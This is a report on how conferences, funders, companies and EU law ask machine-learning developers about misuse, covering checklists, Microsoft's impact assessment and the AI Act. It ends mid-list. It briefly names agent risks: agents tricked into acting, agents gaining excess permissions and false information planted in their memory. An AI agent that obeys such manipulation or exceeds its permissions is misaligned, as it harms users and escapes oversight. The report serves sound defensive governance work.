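# Checking a machine-learning design for misuse: the questions developers are asked and whether the answers change what they build

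## What a misuse check is and how it came to machine learning

A misuse check means asking how people could use a system to do harm, or use it in settings it isn't suited to, while its builders can still change it. In machine learning, conferences, funders, companies and regulators now ask this question, often through a fixed list of prompts. The answer may be a paragraph at the end of a research paper, or a decision about which data to train on, which features to build and who gets access. The practice is recent; NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, first asked its authors this question in 2020.

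Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, used machine learning to design molecules that might become medicines. Its scientists began to consider misuse when the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference, asked the company to speak about how somebody could misuse such software. Switzerland had started the conference in 2014 to follow how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us."

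Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues ran a test so that they would have something to present. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that within hours their software proposed about 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. They published the result in a scientific journal and, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, briefed the White House science office. Nobody made any of the molecules, and predicting that a molecule is toxic falls far short of producing a weapon. The scientists responded that many firms synthesise chemicals to order with few checks. Experienced people had worked with this technology for years without asking how it could be misused, and they found an alarming answer with little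 difficulty once somebody else asked.

### Dual use, misuse, misapplication and failure

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Software that copies a voice from a short recording can restore the voice of a patient who has lost the power of speech, and it can also imitate somebody's grandson on the telephone. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a system to cause harm, as when a swindler calls a grandmother in her grandson's voice and asks for money. Misapplication is the use of a system, often in good faith, for a purpose or in a setting for which nobody designed or tested it. For example, an employer misapplies sleep-tracking wristbands, sold to help people keep regular hours, by using their data to decide which drivers are fit for a night shift. The employer may well consider this a safety measure.

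The voice software and the wristband both work, but a system can also do harm by failing at its intended task. PRIMR's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022) describes a well-known case, an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to predict which patients would benefit from more intensive care. Its designers had used past health care spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients as a group spend less, partly because they have less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their need and they received worse care.

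The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better measure of need would improve the hospital algorithm, but better accuracy does not prevent misuse and may help the person misusing the system. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that facial recognition without any bias can still help an authoritarian state track down dissidents. The line between misuse and misapplication is less clear, since a system that people use outside its tested setting will often fail there too.

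Writers on misuse use terms differently. In *Thorny Roses*, a study of language technology, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) use "dual use" to mean malicious reuse, in contrast to a European Union definition that covers goods with both civilian and military applications. They exclude unintended harms, such as the gender stereotypes that translation systems reproduce. They also exclude tools whose main use is harmful, among which they count software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. A court that uses such software would describe its main use differently, so what counts as dual use depends heavily on who states the intended use.

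### Why ethics boards did not ask

American universities already had committees that review research for harm before it begins. These institutional review boards, or IRBs, must approve studies on human subjects, and they follow the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal departments share. Under the US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (HHS, 2018), a board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that may result, but it should not count the "possible long-range effects" of applying that knowledge among the risks. The Justice Department's version of the rule contained the same instruction in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*.

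Boards may therefore consider the value of the new knowledge a study produces, but not the harm that people may do with it. Elisa Hurley, the executive director of a US research-ethics association, wrote in the PRIMR article that the risks a board may weigh therefore exclude "unscrupulous or careless uses" of AI tools, a phrase that covers both misuse and misapplication. The health department's own advisory committee, SACHRP, observed in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that benefits and harms may both reach everyone, while the regulations let boards consider only the benefits. The committee was mainly worried about bias and profiling of groups, but the clause also excludes misuse.

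Much machine-learning research is never reviewed under that clause. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford University's do not treat a project as human-subjects research if it studies an algorithm and not a person. Projects that do use data about people often qualify for an exemption because the data are public or contain no names. SACHRP concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting the people whose data it uses. A program that designs molecules has no human subjects, so a board would ordinarily have had nothing to review.

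There are reasons to hesitate before striking out the clause and letting the boards take on the question. Boards already vary a great deal in how they judge the narrower matter of risk to subjects, according to the literature reviewed in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), and the consequences of a technology are harder to judge. SACHRP added that many foreseeable harms reach well beyond any single institution, and that leaving them to each university would produce a patchwork of protections.

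### From abuse cases and pathogens to conference papers

People in other fields had been asking about misuse for longer. Software engineers describe what a system should do in use cases, which are short accounts of a user completing a task. Security engineers adapted these into abuse cases, in which the user intends harm and causes damage. A good abuse case sets out who the attacker is, what access they have and what steps they take, which gives the designer something specific to block. Developers now write misuse scenarios for machine-learning systems in much the same form.

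The life sciences contributed both the term "dual use", as used here, and the idea of formal review. Worry about published research grew after the anthrax attacks of 2001. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" in 2004 for beneficial research whose results could be misused. After a months-long dispute over whether journals should publish studies that had made a dangerous bird flu more transmissible, the US government issued an oversight policy on 29 March 2012. *Biosecurity Policy in the US* (Lev and Samimian-Darash, 2014) examines that policy's method of weighing risks and benefits. The 2012 policy covered the funding of such research, and a second policy, issued in September 2014, covered oversight by the institutions that carry it out, according to *The Evolution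 of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

This improved on asking nobody, but it had problems. Imperiale and Casadevall judged that the dual-use label had failed to identify which research needs extra scrutiny. Lev and Samimian-Darash thought weighing risks and benefits was probably the most complicated part of the policy, yet found that it had received curiously little attention. The rules were also tied to public funding, but *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* reports that government now pays for less than half of life-science research. These problems are worse in machine learning, where so many methods are general-purpose that a category of "research of concern" could cover most of the field, and where companies do much of the work on generative models.

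Computing took up the question through peer review. In *It's Time to Do Something*, which first appeared in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed that reviewers of papers and grant proposals require authors to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". They wanted authors to give evidence for the negative impacts, not just mention them. They also hoped for changes to the technology itself. For example, the inventor of a new system for online piecework should ideally design it so that it does not push pay down. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for work that would do more harm than good. They thought a finished paper on such work should still be published, though an author who regularly wrote such papers might lose standing in the field.

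They expected the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied that researchers already make predictions, since papers and proposals routinely promise benefits to society, and that many bad uses are not hard to guess. They noted that a comedian had been asking technology companies how their products could do harm and getting no answer, and argued that if he could think of the questions, computer scientists could too. The reply works well against authors who promise benefits but say they cannot predict harms. It is weaker for misuse, because misuse depends on what a hostile person chooses to do, and most of the proposal's worked examples concern side effects of ordinary use, such as lost jobs and the energy that blockchains consume.

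As a starting rule for what counts as "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This rule is easy to apply and fair to authors, but it leaves out harms that have not yet received such coverage. The makers of a molecule generator, for example, would have had to discuss chemical weapons only after the press had written about that risk.

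NeurIPS acted on the idea two years later, when its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The organisers meant this to include misuse, which they grouped with malfunction in the phrase "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". The call also allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds, for instance for having "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Dual-use research passes that test almost by definition, because its primary purpose is good.

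A weak impact statement could not by itself get a paper rejected. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the advisers received 13 papers. Four were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data sets. Unlike removing a data set, revising the section may not change the research itself. The following year the organisers replaced the separate section with a question about negative impacts in a longer checklist, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). The drug-discovery team was therefore not quite right to complain in 2022 that thinking about misuse "is not even required for machine learning research", though only people who submit papers to a conference have to answer its questions.

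### Who asks now, and when

Researchers seldom ask about misuse on their own. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists and found that they generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, because they had no formal process for it and academia rewards fast publication. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% said they thought about it often or always, and about a third took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 48 people completed the survey, and they probably care more about dual use than their colleagues do, so the true figures may be worse.

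Conferences, funders, companies and regulators ask about misuse at different stages of a project. Conferences ask when researchers submit a paper, by which time the research is complete. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) records that other large AI conferences have followed NeurIPS. Funders ask in the grant application, before the work begins, and at Stanford a panel must finish reviewing a proposal before the researchers receive the money. Companies can ask at any stage because they control the whole project, and they typically ask during design and again before launch. Microsoft's research division, for example, has run an ethics review programme since 2013. Regulators ask whoever places a product on the market, so the developer needs an answer before selling it. Kaffee and colleagues mention new European Union rules that require producers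 of large language models to outline foreseeable misuses and how they would mitigate them.

Many writers in this field want the question asked earlier. *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (2023) argues that it is too late to make substantial changes to a project by the time of submission, and Bernstein and colleagues want researchers to reflect before they choose their data, models and evaluation methods. But asking early does not guarantee a useful answer. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and societal impacts of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews afterwards, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went beyond minor matters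 had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

Kaffee and colleagues designed their checklist for the later stages of a project because harms are often easier to identify once there is something to examine. The drug-discovery case supports this reasoning. When the company received the invitation from Spiez, its software already worked, so its scientists could test how it might be misused. If they had been asked about misuse when they first applied for a grant, they would have had nothing to run.

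## The questions researchers are asked

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS fill in a 16-item checklist, and three of the items bear on misuse. In its 2026 template, NeurIPS tells authors to answer each item "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and to justify the answer in a sentence or two. The organisers reject any paper without the checklist before it reaches reviewers. Reviewers, the area chairs who oversee them and any ethics reviewers can read the answers, and the final version is published with the paper.

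### Impacts, safeguards and the NeurIPS code

In item 10, on broader impacts, authors state whether the paper discusses both the positive and the negative effects its work could have on society. The listed examples start with malicious and unintended uses, and include disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. Authors should consider harm that could occur when the technology works as intended, when people use it as intended but it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it, intentionally or not. Unintentional misuse is close to misapplication, as with the employer and the sleep-tracking wristbands.

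Many NeurIPS papers report basic research with no particular application, and the conference's guidance asks authors to point out a harmful use only if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, it says authors who improve the quality of generative models can reasonably mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. Authors who present a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks needn't mention that it would help people train deepfake models faster.

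This spares theorists from inventing remote harms. But the test depends on how directly a method leads to a harm, not on how large the harm is. A method that makes every model cheaper to train might help misusers more than a small gain in image quality would, yet its authors may still leave misuse out. It also takes some effort to see that a path is direct. The drug-discovery scientists had never considered that a few hours' work could make their software generate designs for nerve agents.

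Authors can truthfully answer "Yes" to item 10 if their paper discusses its impacts, even if it describes a grave risk and they do nothing about it. NeurIPS says that authors "could also discuss" mitigations, such as releasing a model only to approved users or monitoring it for misuse, but doesn't require this.

Item 11 is closer to a question about design. Authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and data sets scraped from the internet. Safeguards include usage guidelines, limits on access and safety filters. Authors who release scraped data should also explain how they avoided including unsafe images. NeurIPS acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks for a "best faith effort". It sets no threshold for high risk, so authors decide whether the item applies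 to them. The item covers only released data and models, so authors who explain a dangerous method in full but release neither could satisfy it by answering "N/A".

In item 9, authors state whether their research conforms "in every respect" to the conference's code of ethics. An answer of "N/A" means that they haven't read the code. The code, which NeurIPS prints in its 2026 handbook, is more specific about misuse than the checklist. Under safety, researchers should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill. Under deception and harassment, they should state whether it could help people commit fraud, impersonate public figures to influence politics, or spread hate speech.

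These duties vary in strength. For most harms, researchers should "consider" or "communicate" a risk, and for security risks they should also recommend or build protections. A few rules are bans. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. Surveillance should not be used to predict a person's race, sexuality or other protected characteristics. The conference can investigate a paper after publication, and its penalties include revoking the paper's published status and informing the authors' employers.

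A "No" on the checklist rarely counts against a paper. NeurIPS calls it "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and it tells reviewers that authors who are open about possible negative impacts should generally be rewarded rather than punished. An author who sees a possible misuse is usually safer mentioning it than leaving it out. The handbook gives a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications" as an example of an ethics concern so clear that the reviewer doesn't need to consult an expert and should just tell the area chair. Reviewers can then use their discretion to ask for a revision before publication, or to recommend rejection and encourage the authors to try another conference. Unaddressed ethical considerations can also justify the lowest overall score.

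If a reviewer is unsure, they can flag the paper for ethics review under one or more of eight headings. Misuse has no heading of its own but could fall under safety and security, deception and harassment, or human rights. The ethics reviewers write comments, and the authors may reply. Only the program chairs, who run the conference's paper selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, and the handbook reserves this for extreme cases.

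### One broad question for language technology

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) submit most of their papers through ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They complete a similar form, the *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Item A2, which applies to every submission, is a single question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?"

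The guidance under A2 mentions malicious uses such as disinformation and surveillance, privacy, security, unfairness to disadvantaged groups, and the energy consumed in training large models. Authors should think about who might benefit from the research and who might suffer, with attention to vulnerable communities. If they see a path to an application, they can explain how they intend people to use the system, how to safeguard it against misuse, or what future research might help.

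Under the guidance, authors should also consider "dual use", but the definition is so broad that it includes harms from a system that simply gives wrong answers. Since one question covers all these risks, an author can answer "Yes" and point to a paragraph about electricity. Readers have to check that paragraph to find out whether the authors thought about misuse. Item 10 of the NeurIPS checklist has the same weakness.

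A separate item, B3, is useful for checking for misapplication. In it, authors report whether they specified the intended use of any data, code or models they created. According to the guidance, the paper should also describe efforts to limit use to safe circumstances. Under another item, ethics board approval does not excuse authors from discussing the effects on society.

As at NeurIPS, "No" is an acceptable answer if the authors justify it. ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects submissions that systematically fail to give either a justification or the section of the paper where the information appears. Reviewers consider the completed form as one factor in their evaluation. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the answers would be published as an appendix to every accepted paper at EMNLP 2025, one of the association's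 main conferences, and at its later conferences. The organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully if they knew the wider community would see their answers. The notice also reminded authors that misleading answers can lead to desk rejection, though a reviewer would have trouble showing that a vague answer about future misuse was misleading.

### ICML and ICLR

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires a separate impact statement, which NeurIPS gave up in 2021. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML told authors to describe the potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects, in a section at the end of the paper. The section does not count towards the page limit. NeurIPS authors who discuss impacts in the main text must fit that discussion within nine pages, so ICML authors have less reason to be brief about impacts.

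However, ICML also supplies a stock statement that authors may copy word for word if their work's implications are "well established" in the field. In it, authors acknowledge that their work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." This saves theorists from padding, but it also lets anyone else meet the requirement without considering misuse. ICML's check on this is that the stock statement will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can only comment, but program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

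Under a companion policy, ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, application or data, and explain the decisions they made. ICML strongly encourages them to propose mitigations where feasible. They need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods that people might apply in unforeseeable or speculative ways. This resembles the direct-path test at NeurIPS and has the same gap, since a general-purpose method can make misuse much easier without pointing to any particular misuse. Under the policy's flag for inappropriate applications, which gives weapons as its example, ICML asks for "a thoughtful discussion of the risks". It does not say that it would refuse such a paper, whereas NeurIPS bans work aimed mainly at lethality.

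In 2026 ICML also began publishing the originally submitted version of each accepted paper along with the final version, the reviews and the authors' replies. Anyone studying impact statements can therefore see whether an author rewrote the statement after a reviewer objected, and whether anything else in the paper changed with it.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) asks for less. All authors must read its code of ethics, follow it and explicitly acknowledge it when they submit. The instructions for the 2027 conference encourage authors to add a paragraph on ethics if they feel their paper raises concerns, and the suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". Authors who see no problem with their work don't have to explain why. Reviewers may raise possible violations of the code, which ICLR describes as a set of principles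 and not as prescriptive.

### A checklist about dual use alone

The conference forms ask about misuse among many other things. Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist devoted to misuse, based on their survey of language-technology researchers. They hoped conferences would add it to their forms.

They ran the survey from April to June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists. Of the 48 people who completed it, 62.5% worked in academia, and most were based in Europe or North America. The questionnaire defined "dual use" as any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose, and 56% agreed with this definition. Participants were not asked whether they had already known the term. Many found the definition too vague, and one asked, "harmful for whom and to what extent?"

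Participants listed the tasks they worked on and how someone could misuse each one. They most often named manipulation, such as disinformation, followed by the oppression of marginalised groups and surveillance. They also rated each task's vulnerability from 1 to 5. Applied language technology averaged 4.3, and information retrieval and text mining averaged 2.7, even though participants named surveillance as the harm from retrieval. Some of these averages may rest on as few as three answers, so the ranking deserves little weight.

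When Kaffee and colleagues asked participants what they did to limit misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% said they chose tasks they thought were hard to misuse. Others wrote about the risks in their papers or restricted access to data and code. The two percentages match 14 and 10 out of 44 but no whole number out of 48 participants, which suggests that the base was 44 coded answers. Only 37.5% felt that their institution supported them in preventing misuse.

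The checklist has eight questions, numbered C1 to C8. The first five concern what the researchers have made:

- **C1** asks whether they explicitly outlined the intended use of their data, models or other products.
- **C2** asks whether companies or governments could use any of these for surveillance.
- **C3** asks about military applications.
- **C4** asks whether anyone could use them to harm or oppress marginalised groups.
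- **C5** asks whether anyone could use them for deliberate manipulation, such as spreading disinformation or polarising people.

Kaffee and colleagues meant C1 to draw out all of a researcher's concerns, but it is an odd question for that purpose because a researcher can describe an intended use without having any concerns. The description does give readers something to compare with later uses. The question would also have helped with the wristbands, whose maker could have stated that nobody had tested them for deciding who is fit to drive.

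A "Yes" to questions C2 to C5 means that a risk exists, whereas on the NeurIPS conference form it means that the authors discussed the risk. Questions C2 to C5 are more direct, but a developer of a general-purpose language model would truthfully answer "Yes" to all four, and the questions don't cover who would misuse the model, how easily, or how much it would add to what that person could already do. A model that slightly improves translation and a tool built to identify anonymous critics of a government could therefore receive identical answers.

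The checklist also covers only four of the nine kinds of harm found in the survey. Kaffee and colleagues thought crime was too broad, cyberbullying too close to oppression, and plagiarism and "ethics washing" too specific. They gave no reason for leaving out censorship. Because the checklist has no question on crime, developers don't have to consider fraud. Those building voice-cloning software, for example, could answer C2 to C5 without thinking about phone scams on elderly people. The NeurIPS code, by contrast, mentions fraud and theft by name.

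The last three questions concern prevention:

- **C6** asks whether researchers used resources from their institution or elsewhere to limit misuse.
- **C7** asks whether their institution gave them ethics training that covered misuse.
- **C8** asks whether its ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it.

The answers to C7 and C8 depend mostly on the employer. A careful researcher would have to answer "No" to C7 if their university offered no suitable training, and many American researchers would have to answer "No" to C8 because their boards do not review research without human subjects. Kaffee and colleagues wanted to start a discussion about such gaps in support, and published answers could show where they are. But a reviewer should not treat a "No" to either question as evidence that the researcher was careless. The checklist also has no question about what the researchers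 changed. C6 comes closest, but a researcher could answer "Yes" after reading a licence and changing nothing in the project.

### What funders ask

Funders can ask about misuse before a project begins. Kaffee and colleagues note that every project funded by the European Union undergoes an ethics review. The European Commission's guidance note on the potential misuse of research lists a few questions for applicants to its Horizon 2020 programme. Could the materials, methods, technologies or knowledge harm people, animals or the environment if somebody modified them? What would happen if they fell into the wrong hands? Could they serve a purpose other than the intended one, and would that be unethical? The Commission counted surveillance technology and tools for profiling people among the work most open to misuse, and machine-learning researchers produce a lot of both.

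The note is more useful on remedies than the conference forms. Applicants can change the research design, for instance by using dummy data, or publish only part of their results. Horizon Europe, the successor programme for 2021 to 2027, kept the question of whether a project's results have potential for misuse.

In May 2024, the United States government replaced its 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use life-science research with a single policy. Its binding requirements cover laboratory work with biological agents and toxins. It only encourages institutions to oversee computational research that could produce a model directly enabling the design of a dangerous pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. That would include some machine-learning models for biology, but probably not a generator of synthetic nerve agents, which are chemical weapons. A presidential order of 5 May 2025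 required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, so applicants may need to check which wording their funding agency now applies.

The table compares the sets at the points that matter most to somebody filling them in. The American entry describes the policy of 2024.

| Question set | When researchers answer | Who reads the answer | Is "no" allowed? | What can follow a bad answer |
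|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 checklist and code | At submission | Reviewers, chairs, ethics reviewers; later the public | Yes, with a justification | A request to revise, a lower score, an ethics flag; rejection in some cases |
| ACL Rolling Review, item A2 | At submission | Reviewers; the public since EMNLP 2025 | Yes, with a justification | Desk rejection for misleading answers or systematic gaps |
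| ICML 2026 impact statement | At submission | Reviewers and chairs; later the public | In effect, through the stock statement | An ethics flag; rejection in extreme cases |
| ICLR code and optional statement | At submission | Reviewers | Authors must acknowledge the code but may omit the statement | Reviewers may raise a violation of the code |
| Kaffee and colleagues' checklist | When choosing an idea and before publication | Whoever reads the paper, if a conference adopts the checklist | Yes | Nothing, unless a conference attaches a penalty |
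| European Commission guidance | In the grant application | Ethics reviewers for the funder | Yes, if the project raises no such risk | Extra conditions on the grant |
| US policy of 2024, computational models | Before and during the research | The institution, if it chooses to review such work | No fixed yes-or-no question | Oversight is encouraged, not required |

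## The questions product teams are asked by companies and by law

Product teams can answer questions about misuse while they are still deciding what to build, and their reviewers may be able to delay a launch. Microsoft (2022) published its questions in the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, the form its teams fill in, and invited other organisations to comment on it.

The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI products, required every team building an AI system to complete the form early, typically while defining what the product should do. Reviewers had to approve it before development started. The team then had to update the form at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

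### Intended uses and stakeholders

Teams begin by describing what they are building, why, and where they will release it. They then list its intended uses. For Microsoft, an intended use states who will use the system, for what task, and where. One feature can have several intended uses. Face recognition, for example, can be used to open an office door to staff or to greet a bank's customers, and the possible harms differ.

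Microsoft's accompanying *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) advises teams to write down every use they can think of, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first", before sorting the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. The guide's example is an invented hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. Its designers intend staff to use it to allocate beds and administrators to use it to schedule nurses' shifts. The unsupported uses are an insurer refusing to pay for days beyond the predicted stay and staff turning patients away because the system predicts a full ward. The misuse is staff hacking into the system to change nurses' shifts.

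The team then answers a set of questions for each intended use. It explains how the system will solve the problem and what evidence would show this, and it fills in a table of stakeholders with the benefits and harms to each. One of the guide's ten prompts for finding stakeholders is "malicious actors". Writing down how a system benefits a hacker is useful because those benefits are the hacker's motive.

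Teams also pick from fixed descriptions of how difficult the task is, how unpredictable the setting is and how closely people supervise the system. Supervision affects misuse because, if a person must approve each output, anyone who tampers with the system must also fool that person.

### The adverse-impact questions

The third part of the form covers adverse impact and contains most of the questions about misuse. Before answering, teams should try to think like a hacker, consider what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagine a very negative news story about it.

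Question 3.1 is about restricted uses, meaning those limited by law or company policy. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules on AI, defines these uses and revises the list from time to time. The public form doesn't include the list, so teams outside Microsoft have to write their own.

Under question 3.2, teams list unsupported uses, meaning foreseeable uses that they did not design or test the system for, or that customers should avoid. For example, checking whether signatures are genuine is an unsupported use of a program designed and tested only to read handwriting. Unsupported use is close to misapplication. Questions 3.3 and 3.4 cover the system's limitations and predictable failures.

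In section 3.5, teams "define system misuse, whether intentional or unintentional", and describe how this misuse could hurt each stakeholder and whether it would affect marginalised groups differently. The guide's example is software that blocks suspicious websites. Attackers could learn to evade it, which most engineers would think of first, but a website owner could also learn to make it block a competitor's site.

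Finally, in 3.6 the team answers "Yes" or "No" to three triggers for what Microsoft calls a sensitive use. Could the use or misuse of the system:

- affect somebody's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, work, housing or health care?
- cause significant physical or psychological injury?
- restrict or undermine anybody's human rights?

If the team answers "Yes" to any of the three, it must report the system to the Office of Responsible AI as early as possible and follow any requirements from the office's review. A restricted use has its own rules. If a serious misuse meets no trigger, the team records it in a summary table at the end of the form and discusses it with its ordinary reviewers.

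The triggers matter because the line between unsupported use and misuse is unreliable. The guide classes the insurer's refusal to pay as an unsupported use, even though the insurer is acting deliberately and harming patients. Teams must work out the consequences of a misuse for each stakeholder, but they only have to list unsupported uses. A team that followed the form literally could name the insurer's plan in 3.2 and never analyse it there. In the guide's example, the triggers still bring the plan to review, since the designers decide that all five uses are sensitive and submit the system.

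The form covers fraud less clearly. Cloning a grandson's voice to steal his grandmother's savings does not obviously affect her legal position or her access to services. The team would have to count her distress as significant psychological injury, which is reasonable, but a team in a hurry might not think of it. Any copy of the form should include a separate trigger for theft.

In the summary table, the team matches each harm to one of the Standard's goals and describes how the design might reduce it. No conference form has an equivalent column. But most of the goals concern accuracy, fairness, human oversight and openness with customers, and none is specifically about stopping misuse. The guide suggests adding a watermark to audio from a synthetic voice that people could use in deepfakes, to signal that AI made it. This helps a broadcaster who checks recordings, but not someone who answers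 the telephone, unless the telephone company checks the call.

### What has changed since 2022

Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer version of the template. Its website still offered the template and guide in March 2026, on a page called *Tools and practices*. One of the company's projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, includes a separate *RAI Assessment Template* that helps developers check their work against the 2022 Standard, but nothing suggests that it replaces the one on the website.

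According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company has rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard. Some requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and others apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models or software agents. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automatic process directs them to the requirements that apply. The three sensitive-use triggers are essentially the same as in 2022, and the programme built on them handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026.

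Microsoft made the change because a one-off assessment of a single model works less well when the risk depends on which tools, data and permissions people connect to it. The 2022 form does have this weakness, since it works best for a product with a few definite uses. For a platform that customers can build almost anything on, the guide tells teams to list one or a few example uses, which leaves most possible misuses unexamined.

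A team that builds an agent (software that acts on a user's behalf) should therefore also ask which accounts the agent can open, whether it can spend money or send messages, and who could trick it into doing so. Microsoft now trains its engineers to look for misuse of an agent's tools, agents that gain more permissions than they should, and false information planted in an agent's memory.

### Harms Modeling and Consequence Scanning

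Microsoft has also published *Harms Modeling*, a guide that is more useful for finding harms than for recording them. It groups harms under four headings: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. It divides each heading into narrower kinds of harm and gives a question for the team and an example for each kind.

Some of these questions are directly about misuse. Under "identity theft", the team considers how somebody could use the technology to impersonate a person. For a maker of voice-cloning software, an obvious answer would be telephone scams. Under "distortion of reality", the team considers whether people could use the technology to alter digital media or physical surroundings. Other questions concern side effects of normal use, such as addiction or overreliance on safety features.

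The team then rates each harm as low, moderate or high on severity, scale, probability and frequency. Severity is how badly the harm would affect a person, and scale is how many people it would reach. Probability is the hardest of the four to rate for deliberate misuse, because it depends on who becomes interested in the system and what else they could use instead. A low rating may simply mean that the team has not heard of anyone trying. It would be safer to let a high severity rating settle the matter when probability is a guess. (An experiment described later in this report tested whether the prompts help people find more harms.)

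Consequence Scanning is lighter. Doteveryone, a British think tank that has since closed, published it in 2019 as a workshop for teams that develop software in short cycles. The participants answer three questions:

- What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature?
- Which positive consequences do we want to focus on?
- Which consequences do we want to mitigate?

They write their answers on notes, discuss them, and sort the consequences into those they can act on, only influence, or only monitor. The prompts for the first question include one about unintended users and uses. The workshop fits into a meeting, so a team can repeat it when planning a new feature. By contrast, Microsoft's guide has several activities, each of which takes at least one session.

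An exercise this light doesn't require anyone to think about an adversary. Product designers can fill a wall with consequences, such as users spending too long on their phones, without considering a person who wants to hurt somebody. In the sorting step, a team may also mistakenly put a swindler's behaviour under "monitor" because it can't control swindlers, although it does control how much audio the software needs to copy a voice and whether the speaker has to consent. Adding a fourth question, about who would want to use the product against somebody else and what access they would need, takes perhaps ten minutes and corrects much of this.

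### Foreseeable misuse in European law

A company can drop its own questions about misuse when they become inconvenient, but the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, makes considering misuse part of a legal duty.

The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider's advertising can therefore change what counts as misuse. If the maker of a sleep-tracking wristband tells employers that it will identify tired drivers,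 using it to choose drivers for a night shift becomes part of the intended purpose.

This definition applies whatever the user's motives. It covers an employer who misapplies the wristband in good faith, and it can also cover a criminal if the criminal's behaviour is foreseeable. The Act is less clear about how much hostile ingenuity a provider must foresee. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". Voice-cloning scams clearly qualify, since they have already happened many times. The drug-discovery scientists' nerve agents are a harder case, because they were easy to find but nobody had thought to look. The word "reasonably" suggests that a court would consider what a competent provider should have foreseen, so not having thought about the misuse would be a poor defence.

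The duty that uses the definition is in Article 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and it applies to high-risk systems. Providers must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, in four steps:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
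3. Evaluate further risks that come to light after the system is on the market.
4. Adopt suitable measures against the risks.

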